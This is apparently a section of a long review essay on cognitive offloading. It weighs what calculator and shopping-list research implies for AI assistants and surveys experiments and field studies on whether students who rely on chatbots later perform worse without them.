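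LaCour and colleagues also cite newer studies that link calculator use to weaker mathematics, though the link could arise because weaker students use calculators more often. One of these studies, Boyle and Farreras's *The Effect of Calculator Use on College Students' Mathematical Performance*, randomly assigned 200 college students to work with or without a calculator. Like the test of nine-year-olds, it measures only how much worse students do without the tool.

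### How an assistant differs from a calculator

A working calculator almost never gets a sum wrong. When it shows a wrong number, the user has usually entered the wrong thing. *Going Deeper*, a section of an online mathematics text, gives the example of (2 + 6)/(3 + 1), which equals 2. Someone who types 2 + 6 ÷ 3 + 1 from left to right gets 5, because the calculator does the division first. An AI assistant can usually handle a clumsily typed sum, but it also makes mistakes, and the user can't easily tell which answers contain them. Someone who asks 20 questions a day of an assistant that is right 99% of the time gets about 73 wrong answers a year. A user who never checks the answers will eventually act on a mistake, a risk that barely exists with a calculator's arithmetic.

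People who use calculators still have to decide what to calculate. One of the rigged problems asked what a student paid per credit hour if four three-hour classes cost $6,766 in total. Someone solving it has to work out that there are 12 hours and that the cost should be divided by 12. The calculator does only the division, so the user still practises the other steps. A user who pastes the whole question into an assistant doesn't practise any of them.

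A nurse with a calculator still has to decide whether to multiply or divide to get the right dose. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students* reviews three studies of calculators in dosage exams. In one, students with calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. In another, calculators improved performance slightly but didn't help with conceptual problems. The third found no significant difference. An AI assistant might well have prevented some of the conceptual errors, which is an advantage, but it would have done so by taking over conceptual work that calculators leave to the nurse.

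This also limits what we can infer from the gains in problem solving. Both meta-analyses found that pupils who used calculators became slightly better at solving problems, by about 0.2 standard deviations. A likely reason is that the calculator did the long sums, which left pupils more time to think about the problem. An assistant that solves the problem leaves them nothing to use that time for, unless the teacher sets something harder.

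With a calculator, a rough estimate often exposes a mistake. Suppose someone wants 48 × 52 and the screen shows 24,960. Both numbers are close to 50, and 50 × 50 is 2,500, so the answer is about ten times too big. She probably typed 480 instead of 48. The check takes a few seconds and doesn't require her to do the multiplication, though it wouldn't catch a small error, such as 2,486 instead of the correct 2,496. It is available to anyone using a calculator, but LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated before calculating.

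A rough estimate can catch a calculator error, but it won't reveal a false premise in a fluent argument. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant when she must give notice to her landlord. It replies that her lease requires 60 days' notice and ends on 31 August, so she must write by 2 July. The reasoning is valid and the date is worked out correctly, but her lease actually requires 90 days, which makes the deadline 2 June. Sixty days is an ordinary notice period, so the answer looks plausible. To find the mistake, she has to realise that the notice period needs checking and look it up in the lease. With a longer argument, she might have to check every premise.

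Arithmetic is unusual in how often its answers are easy to check, and people mostly use assistants for other things. Some of an assistant's answers are also easy to check, such as code the user can run. People who lack a feel for the numbers, though, can find some of a calculator's answers hard to check, like the students who accepted 3.45.

The last difference is how much of a task people hand over. A calculator takes over a narrow set of operations, while an assistant can read the question, choose a method, carry it out and write up the answer. But someone who has already decided to subtract 1/2 from 7/8 and asks an assistant only for the result is using it as a calculator. In *It's not like a calculator*, Lodge, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that calculators are a poor model for how students will use generative AI, and instead describe several kinds of relationship a student might have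 with it. That seems better than asking whether AI in general is like a calculator, because the same student may use it like one for one task and have it write her whole essay for another.

### Which parts of the reassurance carry over

The calculator trials support one hopeful conclusion about AI. People can still learn to do a task that a tool can do for them, provided they are also taught the task and practise it. This should reassure a teacher who lets 14-year-olds use an assistant for a step they have already mastered. The trials don't justify the same reassurance about nine-year-olds who are still learning that step, or about students of any age who use the assistant in place of the lesson.

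Chalkidis and Søgaard think that calculators do adults little or no harm because adults already know the operations. That is plausible, but the meta-analyses don't test it, because they covered schoolchildren, whose lessons and homework kept them practising arithmetic. An adult who leaves all her sums to a calculator, or all her reports to an assistant, has no teacher to make her practise.

The popular argument also leaves out why arithmetic survived. Schools kept teaching it, and many tests still excluded calculators, partly because people were worried. *Calculators as a case study for GenAI adoption in education* recommends looking at how schools used calculators in practice before drawing any lesson for AI. If that worry helped preserve the skill, the history of the calculator is a better reason to keep teaching and testing children's writing and reasoning without an assistant than to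 stop worrying about AI.

The reassurance from calculators fails most clearly when people need to catch mistakes. People have done well with calculators mainly because the machines are right, which is also the main reason to judge a person and a reliable tool together. When LaCour and colleagues made the calculator unreliable, most students accepted an answer that was 15% too high. Students who grew suspicious of the subtraction still used the calculator for later problems about as often as everyone else.

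## How far the grocery-list evidence transfers

A grocery list, the other example in the encyclopedia's account of Salomon, takes over even less of the work than a calculator. Someone who writes down eggs, flour and lemons no longer has to remember them, but she still has to decide what to cook and check the cupboard. The list stores items rather than a method, and the items change each week, so she can forget them once they are written down without losing anything she will need after the shopping is done.

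People sometimes use an AI assistant as they would a grocery list, for example to keep track of a flight time. But if someone asks it to plan a week of meals and write the list, it also decides what they will eat. Research on lists therefore applies directly to only a small part of what people hand to assistants. It is still useful because it shows what happens to people's memory of something they have off-loaded, and how often they notice that someone has changed the stored copy.

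### Lists in shops

Studies of real shoppers mostly show how well lists work. Block and Morwitz (1999), in *Shopping Lists as an External Memory Aid for Grocery Shopping*, studied what influences people to write items down and then buy them. Listonic, a company that sells a shopping-list app, says in its blog post *4 reasons why making a shopping list is good for your brain* that they found shoppers bought over 80% of the items on their lists. *SUPERMARKET SHOPPING LISTS* (1993) compared matched groups of shoppers in a New Zealand city and found that those with a written list spent less on average, though careful spenders may be more likely to write lists.

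These are effects *with* a list, so they don't show how well the same shoppers would remember without one. Shoppers may not know this either, since in a study of 700 people reported by HealthDay (2016), they couldn't correctly predict which items they would forget. Someone who lists only what she expects to forget will probably leave off some items she needed to include.

### Forgetting what one has written down

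Researchers have to take a list away to find out what people remember of it. Eskritt and Ma (2014), in *Intentional forgetting*, did this with notes for Concentration, a game in which players turn over two face-down cards at a time to find matching pairs. They showed 91 students 32 cards face up. Some students made notes for the game, which took a little over three minutes on average, and the others studied the cards for the same length of time. The researchers then took the notes away without warning.

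Both groups remembered about equally well which pictures they had seen, but the note-takers remembered fewer of the locations. The note-takers must have paid attention to the locations, because most of them had drawn the cards in a grid. Eskritt and Ma's explanation is that the note-takers let themselves forget the locations because these were in their notes, but kept the pictures in mind because they needed them to look anything up.

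Kelly and Risko (2019) found something similar with lists of words. People usually recall the first few words of a list best, probably because they rehearse them most. This advantage was smaller among people who unexpectedly lost their list than among people who had known they would have to manage without it. Kelly's thesis, *On the effects of offloading memory on memory performance*, presents this as support for the idea that off-loading a word may work much like being told to forget it. *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* describes another of Kelly and Risko's findings, that people spend significantly less time studying a list when they expect to have it later. At least part of the forgetting therefore comes from studying the words less.

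Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, let people choose how much to off-load. Their 172 students copied patterns of 12 pictures on a tablet that showed the original and the copy only one at a time. Students could look back after every picture or memorise several at once. Half the students had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to see the original, so they looked at it less often (2.3 times per pattern, compared with 3.6 for the others). They also took longer to copy a pattern, at 55 seconds against 49, even without counting the waits. But in a surprise test at the end, they put 7.1 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 5.9 for the others.

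In another of their experiments, some students could copy only one picture at a time, which forced them to off-load as much as possible. On a later memory test, those who hadn't expected it placed 1.8 pictures correctly, and those who had known about it placed 4.2, close to the 4.7 and 5.2 of students who had copied as they liked. The same amount of off-loading left very different memories, which fits Salomon's view that a person's goals affect what stays with her. However, the students who knew about the test also spent about ten seconds longer on each pattern, which may explain some of the difference.

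### Forgetting an item and losing a skill

None of this forgetting is evidence that a skill has decayed. Someone who can't remember that the answer to yesterday's fraction problem was 3/8 may still know how to find a common denominator. Similarly, the students who forgot where a picture of a snowman was may be as good at memorising pictures as they were before. To find out, researchers would have to test them on new pictures without notes, for the same reason that Trattner wants new problems in a test of transfer.

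Grinschgl and colleagues gave their students two general tests of short-term memory after the copying. In the experiment with the two-second waits, students who had off-loaded more did as well on these tests as the others, although they remembered fewer of the patterns. This shows that people can remember less of the material they off-load without their general short-term memory getting worse. But it isn't very reassuring about long-term use, because memory is unlikely to weaken in under an hour.

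The note-takers in another of Eskritt and Ma's experiments even did better without their notes than people who had never had any. In this experiment, 36 students played Concentration five times with 30 cards. Half of them could take notes during the first four games, and nobody could in the fifth. If four games with notes had weakened their ability to play from memory, the note-takers should have done worse in the last one. They finished it in 18.5 turns on average, compared with 22.6 for the students who had played from memory all along. (A simulated player with a perfect memory needed about 8.5.)

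The likely reason is that the other students still remembered the earlier layouts and mixed them up with the new one, which psychologists call proactive interference. They had done better in their first game than in their fifth, so playing from memory hadn't made them any better at it. This limits how far the result applies to assistants, because people do get better at fractions and at drafting arguments by practising. Someone who off-loads these tasks misses that improvement, while the note-takers had no such improvement to miss.

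Items and skills are also harder to separate outside the laboratory. A person has to remember some multiples of 6 and 4 to see that 12 is a common denominator for 5/6 − 1/4. A doctor who can't remember that two drugs interact may never think to look it up. So someone who off-loads enough facts might reason worse even though she still knows the method. Experiments with unrelated words and pictures can't detect this, because participants don't have to reason with the material they memorize.

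### Saving one file to learn the next

Forgetting what is safely stored can help people learn something else. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, summarise three experiments by Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone (2015). Participants studied a file of words and then a second list. They remembered the second list better if they believed the file had been saved and they could use it later. Storm and Stone's explanation is again that the old words interfered less with the new ones.

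When the saving process seemed unreliable, the benefit disappeared, presumably because people kept trying to remember the first file. To get the benefit, a person has to trust the storage enough to stop trying to remember what is in it. With an assistant, she has to judge whether it is reliable, and she may then no longer remember enough to notice if it isn't.

The best-known claim of this kind is the "Google effect", the tendency to forget information people expect to be able to look up. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported that people who typed trivia into a computer remembered less of it if they thought the computer had saved their entries than if they thought it had erased them. People were also better at recalling which folder a fact was in than the fact itself.

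Attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated one of the experiments, in which hard trivia questions had seemed to make people think of computers, and failed to get the same result. A second attempt in 2020 was inconclusive. Both attempts tested what comes to people's minds, though, not what they forget. Schooler and Storm later reproduced the forgetting, but only among people who had already seen that saved files stayed available. That agrees with the research on lists, so the forgetting is probably real when people have good reason to trust that what they saved will still be there.

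### The altered lists

If people forget what they have written down, they may not notice when someone changes it. Risko, Kelly and colleagues tested this in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (2019) by secretly adding a word to people's lists. Each of 72 students heard a list of about 20 unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed them into a computer file. The screen then went dark while the student counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the file came back, the student used it to write down the words she had heard and rated her confidence that she had heard each one, from 0% to 100%.

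No one tampered with the file in the first three rounds. In the fourth, a researcher typed an extra word into it during the counting, either at the top or in the middle. All 72 students wrote the word down, but 19 of them gave it a confidence of 0%, so writing it down doesn't show that a student was fooled. Of those 19, 17 had the extra word at the top of the list. Average confidence in the extra word was 46% when it was at the top and 79% when it was in the middle, compared with 89% for words the students had heard.

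Few students mentioned the extra word on their own. Even when the researchers asked whether anything stood out in the last list, 56% of those with the word at the top and 86% of those with it in the middle showed no sign of having noticed. The researchers then told them the list might contain an added word and asked them to pick it out. In the first group 53% chose correctly, and in the second 28%, compared with about 5% expected from guessing.

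In a later experiment with 120 students, Risko and colleagues replaced the writing with a direct question about each word. With their files in front of them, about 78% said they had probably or definitely heard the added word. Without their files, the students said this of only 4% of new words. The contrast somewhat overstates the file's effect, since nearly every right answer with the file was "yes" and saying so may have become a habit. But students were slower to accept an added word in the middle of the list than a genuine one, so some may have briefly doubted it and overruled the doubt.

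Many students also came to remember the added word as genuine. When they later had to answer without the file, nearly half said it had been on the list, compared with 70% for genuine words. In a smaller experiment with 40 students, the figures were 60% and 66%, too close to tell apart. Less than a minute after typing a list themselves, these healthy students were in much the same position as Clark and Chalmers's Twin Otto, whose notebook contains the wrong address.

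### Warnings and trust

Pereira and colleagues tried two ways of making people more alert. In two experiments, they told people after the fourth round that a word had been added to their list, then secretly added another in the fifth. In a third, they told some people in advance that they wouldn't have their list for the last round, but gave it to them anyway. The table shows how often people accepted the added word as one of the originals, and how often they accepted the genuine word just before it.

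| | Added word | Genuine word |
|---|---|---|
| 32 students, before they knew of any tampering | 94% | 100% |
| The same students, after they knew | 72% | 100% |
| 80 people online, before they knew | 78% | 93% |
| The same people, after they knew | 41% | 90% |
| 80 people online who expected to have their list | 66% | 94% |
| 80 people online who expected not to have it | 44% | 91% |

Doing another round might explain some of the drop after the notice, but among another 80 people who never received a notice, the rate fell only from 65% to 58%. The notice also didn't make people reject everything, since they still accepted nearly all the genuine words. But between 41% and 72% still accepted an added word right after learning that someone had tampered with their list.

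Expecting to lose the list probably worked differently, by giving people a reason to learn the words, which they could then compare with the list. When Pereira and colleagues asked participants to pick out the added word, 75% of those who had expected to lose the list chose correctly, compared with 54% of those who had expected to keep it. Pereira and colleagues point out that the surprise of getting the list back might also have made the first group suspicious.

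The difference matters for anyone who wants people to check an assistant's work. A warning can make people stop trusting the store blindly, but it can't restore a memory they never formed. Vigilance can also make people reject correct entries. In the two online experiments, people who rejected the added word had already accepted fewer genuine words in the early rounds, about 80% compared with over 90% for everyone else.

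### From one's own list to an assistant's answer

Someone who writes a list has an advantage over someone who uses an assistant, because an entry she didn't write may feel unfamiliar. Students were less confident about added words, which suggests that these often did feel unfamiliar. An assistant's user can't rely on this feeling, because the whole answer is new to her. If people miss an added word in a list they typed a minute ago, they should find it even harder to catch a wrong sentence in a text they didn't write. This is an inference, since neither Risko's group nor Pereira's tested AI assistants.

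The grocery-list evidence transfers most plausibly to details that a person could check only from memory. Suppose a manager attends a meeting, and an AI assistant's summary of it includes a decision that nobody made. She is in the position of the students with the added word, except that she may have paid less attention because she expected a summary. The added decision will also fit the rest of the meeting, whereas the added words were unrelated to the rest of the list. Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, found that people who off-loaded a list remembered fewer of its words and were more likely to "remember" certain words that hadn't been on it. They suggest that off-loading affects memory for the gist of a list differently from memory for its exact words. A person who remembers only the gist of a meeting is unlikely to notice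 an added decision that fits it.

The inference is weaker for errors that a person can catch by thinking. The students had to rely on memory because a word that didn't belong looked no different from the 20 other unrelated words on the list. A vegetarian who finds bacon on her grocery list can tell it's a mistake without remembering what she wrote. The students with the rigged calculator also did better when they could compare its answer with something they knew. Catching errors like these depends on whether the user still has the relevant knowledge and uses it.

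Users may also be more suspicious of an assistant than the students were of their own files, because most people have heard that AI systems make things up, while the students had no reason to expect tampering. Pereira's results suggest that such knowledge helps, though many people will still miss errors. Researchers could test the net effect of these influences by planting the same mistakes in notes that some people wrote themselves and others received from an assistant. They would need to include some mistakes that a reader can find by reasoning and some that she can find only by remembering, because authorship might matter a great deal for one kind and hardly at all for the other.

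## Whether learners who off-load to AI do worse alone

A learner who gets her answers from an assistant may miss practice that she needs for the next problem. Salomon's account predicts that collecting answers from an assistant leaves little residue, and that working with it as an engaged partner leaves some. Several groups of researchers have taken the assistant away and tested people on new problems. Their results mostly support the first prediction. The second is harder to judge because people usually chose how to use the assistant.

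### Taking GPT-5 away

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 and could type "answer?" to get the solution. The sidebar then disappeared without warning for the last three. The control group did all 15 alone. Anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution, so the controls practised with feedback. The second experiment also used fractions, and the third used reading passages from practice materials for the SAT, the American college admissions test.

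The table shows how people did on the last three problems, when nobody had any help.

| | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, controls | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

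The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI. The AI group therefore kept weak participants like those removed from the control group.

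By a rough calculation, this flaw could account for most of the gap. If the researchers had removed the same share of both groups, about 44 more people would have left the AI group. If those 44 solved only 10% of the final problems, the other 141 must have solved about 72%, almost as many as the controls. The true figures may be less extreme.

In the second experiment, everyone first did three easy problems alone, and Liu and colleagues dropped only those who solved none of them or failed the attention check. The AI group lost about 12% of its participants and the control group 13%. The researchers also gave the controls a sidebar with solutions the controls had already seen, and took it away when they removed the AI from the other group. The gap shrank to six points, or 0.2 standard deviations. This is the most trustworthy estimate for fractions. The reading experiment also had a pretest,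 and its 13-point gap suggests that the effect isn't confined to arithmetic, though the sample was much smaller.

These experiments test half of the first prediction, that people who off-load do worse than people who practise unaided. Nobody went without practice altogether, so the experiments can't show whether copying answers is better than doing nothing. The participants were adults, most of whom had presumably learned fractions at school, so they were reviewing fractions more than learning them.

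### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, and the controls, who had practised unaided, solved 77%. The hint-seekers therefore showed no sign of the extra benefit that skill stretching might bring.

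People chose their own way of using the assistant, so the 11 points between the two groups may reflect who they were. Their pretest scores didn't differ significantly, which is somewhat reassuring. But the remaining 12% said they hadn't used the assistant at all, and they solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the controls. Both groups had worked without help. The likeliest reason for the difference is that people who turn down free answers are more able or more determined, in ways that three easy problems can't detect. If this kind of selection can produce a 12-point gap, it could also produce one of 11 points. (There were only 37 of these people, so chance may have played a part.)

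### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving students different assistants (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the set-up. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the solutions. All the students then took an exam without AI.

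According to Knowledge at Wharton, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group during practice, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the controls, and the GPT Base group scored 17% lower. These percentages are relative to the controls' average, so if the controls had averaged 50 marks out of 100 in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 41.5.

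This is evidence that the way people work with an assistant affects what they retain, and it is better evidence than the comparison of hints and answers because the researchers decided who got which assistant. It also suggests that getting a lot of help doesn't by itself cause the harm, since the students whose practice scores rose most showed no loss in the exam. Bastani and colleagues think the GPT Base group used the chatbot as a "crutch".

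The tutor more than doubled students' practice scores, but they ended up no better at mathematics than students who used a textbook. In Salomon's terms, it had a large effect *with* the tool and no visible effect *of* it. The tutor is clearly the better choice for a school deciding between the two assistants, but a school whose students already do their exercises has less reason to buy either.

### Homework in one Chinese county

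Four classroom sessions can't show what happens when students use AI for years. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used 30 months of school records to study 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. During that time, the share of students who used AI rose from almost zero to about 80%. The researchers compared the change in students' results after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it.

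From about six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and they spent about 45 minutes on each assignment, down from 64. But their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower in the high school entrance exam and 18% lower in the university entrance exam. Monthly exam scores fell by about 5% among students who reported using AI for less than an hour a week, and by about 30% among those who reported using it for five hours or more.

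These estimates assume that, without AI, users' results would have moved in parallel with non-users' results. The assumption is plausible because the two groups had almost identical scores before the users started. The main worry is that a student who loses interest in school might start using AI and stop studying at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues answer that scores hardly ever fell this far without AI, even in 2022 and 2023, when few students had it. They found only five such cases. This is good reason to think that AI caused most of the fall, though smaller setbacks could account for some of it. The evidence on entrance exams is weaker, because the researchers saw each student's result only once or twice. They also relied on students to report when they had started using AI.

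Most of the loss was among students who finished their homework very fast. After more than five months with AI, 81% of users took less than 50 minutes per assignment, which is faster than any non-user. These students got high marks for homework but low marks in exams. Users who took between 50 and 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long. Their homework marks were higher than the non-users', so they probably used AI for homework but still did some of the work themselves.

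This is what Salomon would have expected, and it resembles the result for hint-seekers. Students who kept working learned as much as they would have without AI, and no more. But students chose how long to spend on homework, and Strömberg and colleagues warn against treating the link between that time and exam scores as causal. The time saved was only 5 or 6% of weekly study time, which seems too little to lower exam scores by 20%. The researchers suspect that the same students also off-loaded smaller assignments and learned less in class because they hadn't practised at home.

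Cognitive Resonance's *The 50 Percent Problem*, a commentary that treats the study as proof of serious harm, quotes an email from Strömberg saying that only four students spent over 65 minutes on homework more than five months after starting to use AI. Non-users averaged 64 minutes, so a large share of them must have taken longer than that. The email is surprising because one would expect many light users of AI, particularly those who used it for less than an hour a week, to have kept their old habits. It would be useful to see whether data from another county look the same.

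The loss also shrank over time. Five months after students started using AI, their exam scores were down by about 25% in early 2023 and by about 16% in June 2025. The pattern was similar among the earliest users, so a change in who used AI doesn't explain it. Perhaps students or their teachers were learning to limit the damage.

### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of off-loading in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They couldn't see who used AI, so they compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving things around on the screen.

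In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high-school students and didn't change among fifth-graders. Over the same period, the odds of a right answer to a word problem on college mathematics placement tests fell by 25% relative to graph problems when someone supervised the test, and rose by 85% when nobody did.

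A 25% fall in the odds of a right answer is smaller than it sounds. If students used to get 80% of word problems right, their odds would fall from 4 to 1 to 3 to 1, which is 75% right. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 2% to one of 44%, which would leave them with between about 69% and just under 80% right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* says that scores on these problems fell from about 80% to about 60%, and calls this a drop of roughly 25% in the odds. That mixes up two measures, since a fall from 80% to 60% would cut the odds by more than 60%. The 25% estimate is more reliable because it uses questions that the platform assigned at random and takes account of how students did on graph problems.

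The rise in unsupervised scores is convincing evidence that students use AI on tests when nobody is watching. It's less clear that using AI for practice caused the fall in supervised scores. If students had become worse at reading, for example, that would also have hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no explanation other than AI predicts the whole pattern, but two causes together could produce it, with weaker reading lowering the supervised scores and AI raising the unsupervised ones. The researchers also drew their data on study time and on test results from different groups of students, so they couldn't follow anyone from one to the other. (Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.)

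Taken alone, this study is weaker evidence of harm than the one from China, but it is useful because it comes from another country and doesn't depend on students' reports of when they started using AI.

### Studies that found little or no harm

Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, found no loss of skill in a computer game. Their 189 participants scored points by steering a marker to intercept moving targets, some worth more than others. An AI planner showed some participants where to click next during the first half of the session, the second half or both. People generally scored higher with the suggestions, but those who had them only in the first half showed no later harm or benefit.

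Players with suggestions still had to watch the screen and make every move, so they practised much of the game. On Salomon's view, it isn't surprising that they lost little. But they played for only 16 minutes in total, and each group had fewer than 50 people, so a difference as small as the one in the second fraction experiment could easily have gone unnoticed.

The evidence from logic puzzles is mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to put six objects in order by following five rules. In the middle part of the experiment, two of the three groups could give up a few points to have an AI reveal where one object belonged. The researchers randomly varied how many points this took. Afterwards, everyone solved further puzzles alone.

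On these final puzzles, the three groups were equally accurate. The group with the cheaper help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had AI. Its speed at placing objects correctly also improved less over the experiment, by 1.3 objects per minute compared with 1.95, but that difference was significant only by a lenient standard. Many people with access to help never asked for it, which would have made any effect look smaller.

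Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help improved more. Once they took this into account, the number of requests made no difference. In an earlier experiment on logical reasoning, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that heavy users of AI fell behind comparable people, while light users did about as well as people who used none. Both findings fit the idea that AI does harm when it replaces a person's own effort. But here too, the participants chose how long to try and how much help to get.

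Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied much more skilled people, following 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't observe AI use either, so he inferred it from a pattern in people's practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts overall and fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, the skill ratings of ordinary users who showed this pattern more strongly rose about 6% less than average. People who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no clear loss. Those among them who joined the site in the AI era and then moved further towards the pattern before a major contest tended to be in higher-scoring teams.

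Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to support their practice and screen out those who use it to replace practice. That may be right, but programmers who are getting better will also solve more problems at the first attempt. The pattern could therefore reflect skill as much as AI use, which would explain why it goes with higher contest scores. The shift towards it also didn't clearly coincide with the release of the main AI tools, so the study provides little evidence on whether AI helps or harms the best programmers.

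### When people learn more with AI

The strongest evidence that ordinary chatbots can help people learn comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it, and a randomly chosen group could use AI. On a short test without AI straight afterwards, the AI group scored 7 percentage points higher than the controls, who scored 56%. On an unannounced test a week later, the AI group scored 4 points higher than the controls, who scored 50%. The AI group also wrote somewhat better essays without help that day.

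The first result may be inflated, because more students in the AI group broke the rules of the test. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the advantage roughly in half. No one broke the rules a week later, but the differences then could be due to chance (p = 0.07 for the test and 0.08 for the essays). Still, this is one of the few experiments with the kind of delay Trattner asks for, and it found no sign that access to AI harmed learning on average.

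Most of the students who used AI had it explain things to them. A week later, students who had used it only for explanations scored about a quarter of a standard deviation above the controls, while those who had used it only to do the work scored about the same amount below. The second figure is almost useless by itself because it probably rests on six or seven students. But those students had handed in much better essays than the controls in the first session, and that advantage had disappeared a week later.

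Several differences may explain why AI helped these students but harmed those in China and Turkey. Students with AI in this experiment studied for as long as the others, but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and looking things up. The Chinese students finished their homework sooner. The students in this experiment could also win money for right answers, which gave them a reason to learn, whereas people in the fraction experiments were paid the same however they did. The material may matter too, since a clear explanation can teach someone how gene editing works, but becoming fluent at fractions also takes practice.

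Purpose-built tutors have done well in other trials. Strömberg and colleagues describe one in which first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time with an AI tutor than in an active-learning class. Because good teaching is a demanding comparison, this is stronger evidence than any of the results on hints that an assistant can beat ordinary practice. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 experiments on AI and learning. But many of these experiments tested customised tools, and they compared AI with different things, so we can't use the average to predict the effect of an ordinary chatbot.

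NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, reports that a journal retracted a meta-analysis of 51 studies that had found large benefits from ChatGPT, because of discrepancies in the analysis. Even reliable gains in trials may not reach most students. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* warns that losses from unguided use, like those in China, could far outweigh the gains from the bank's own controlled programmes.

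Workplace studies also show mixed results. Yao describes a call-centre study in which staff who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before using it. He also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, who were later given a task without AI. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers suggest that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Finding no average difference therefore doesn't rule out harm to some learners.

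### Lost practice, less persistence or a passing dip

There are three main explanations for why people do worse alone after using an assistant. They may have missed the practice that gave others the skill. They may have become less persistent, because they now expect quick answers or never found out what they can do by themselves. Or their effort may drop only briefly after the assistant is taken away.

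Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their experiments can't separate these explanations. In each experiment, the AI group solved fewer problems than the controls and skipped more. The difference in skipping was about half the difference in solving (9 versus 17 percentage points, 3 versus 6, and 7 versus 13). The extra skips could reflect either less persistence or less skill.

Another of their results suggests that effort played some part. People who had mainly asked for answers scored 11 points lower at the end than on their own pretest, while the controls stayed level. A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions. Missed practice could still explain the decline if the final problems were harder than the pretest and the controls kept up only because they had practised. Otherwise, the people who had asked for answers must have been trying less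 hard.

The Turkish exam has the same limitation. Strömberg and colleagues note that the students took it in the same 90-minute session as the practice. The game and the logic puzzles also ended with immediate tests, so none of these experiments can show whether any effect lasted until the next day.

A temporary drop in effort can't easily explain the results from China. The entrance exams decide which high school or university students can attend, so students have a strong reason to try. The loss in entrance exam scores also took about two years to reach its full size, while the loss in monthly exam scores took about six months. We should expect this difference if students are missing practice, because the monthly exams cover recent lessons and the entrance exams cover several years of lessons. A gradual loss of persistence could produce a similar pattern, but it wouldn't explain as naturally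 why the loss took longer to develop in the entrance exams.

The ALEKS records are weak evidence for the same conclusion. In supervised tests, students spent as long on word problems, relative to graph problems, as they had before ChatGPT. If they had been giving up sooner, that time should have fallen. They seem to have kept trying but got fewer answers right, although the figures for time and correct answers come from separate sets of records.

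A 12-week chess-training experiment also provides some evidence of lasting effects. Some students could ask an AI for help whenever they liked, while others got tips only when the system offered them. The first group asked for help about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. They learned less than the second group, and Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the difference was still there weeks after the training ended. Both groups had AI help, so the experiment doesn't show that either did worse than it would have without AI.

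Missed practice is therefore the best explanation for the long-run losses, while lower effort probably contributes to the short-run ones. To find out how much, researchers could repeat the second fraction experiment with an added group that does no practice, and test different people immediately, the next day and a week later. They could pay half of them well for right answers. If the gap disappeared by the next day, that would mean the drop in performance was temporary. If it lasted but was smaller among the people who were paid, that would mean the AI users had become less willing to persist. If it was still there after a week, even among the people who were paid, that would mean the AI users had failed to learn something the others had learned.

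## Whether people who off-load can still catch the assistant's errors

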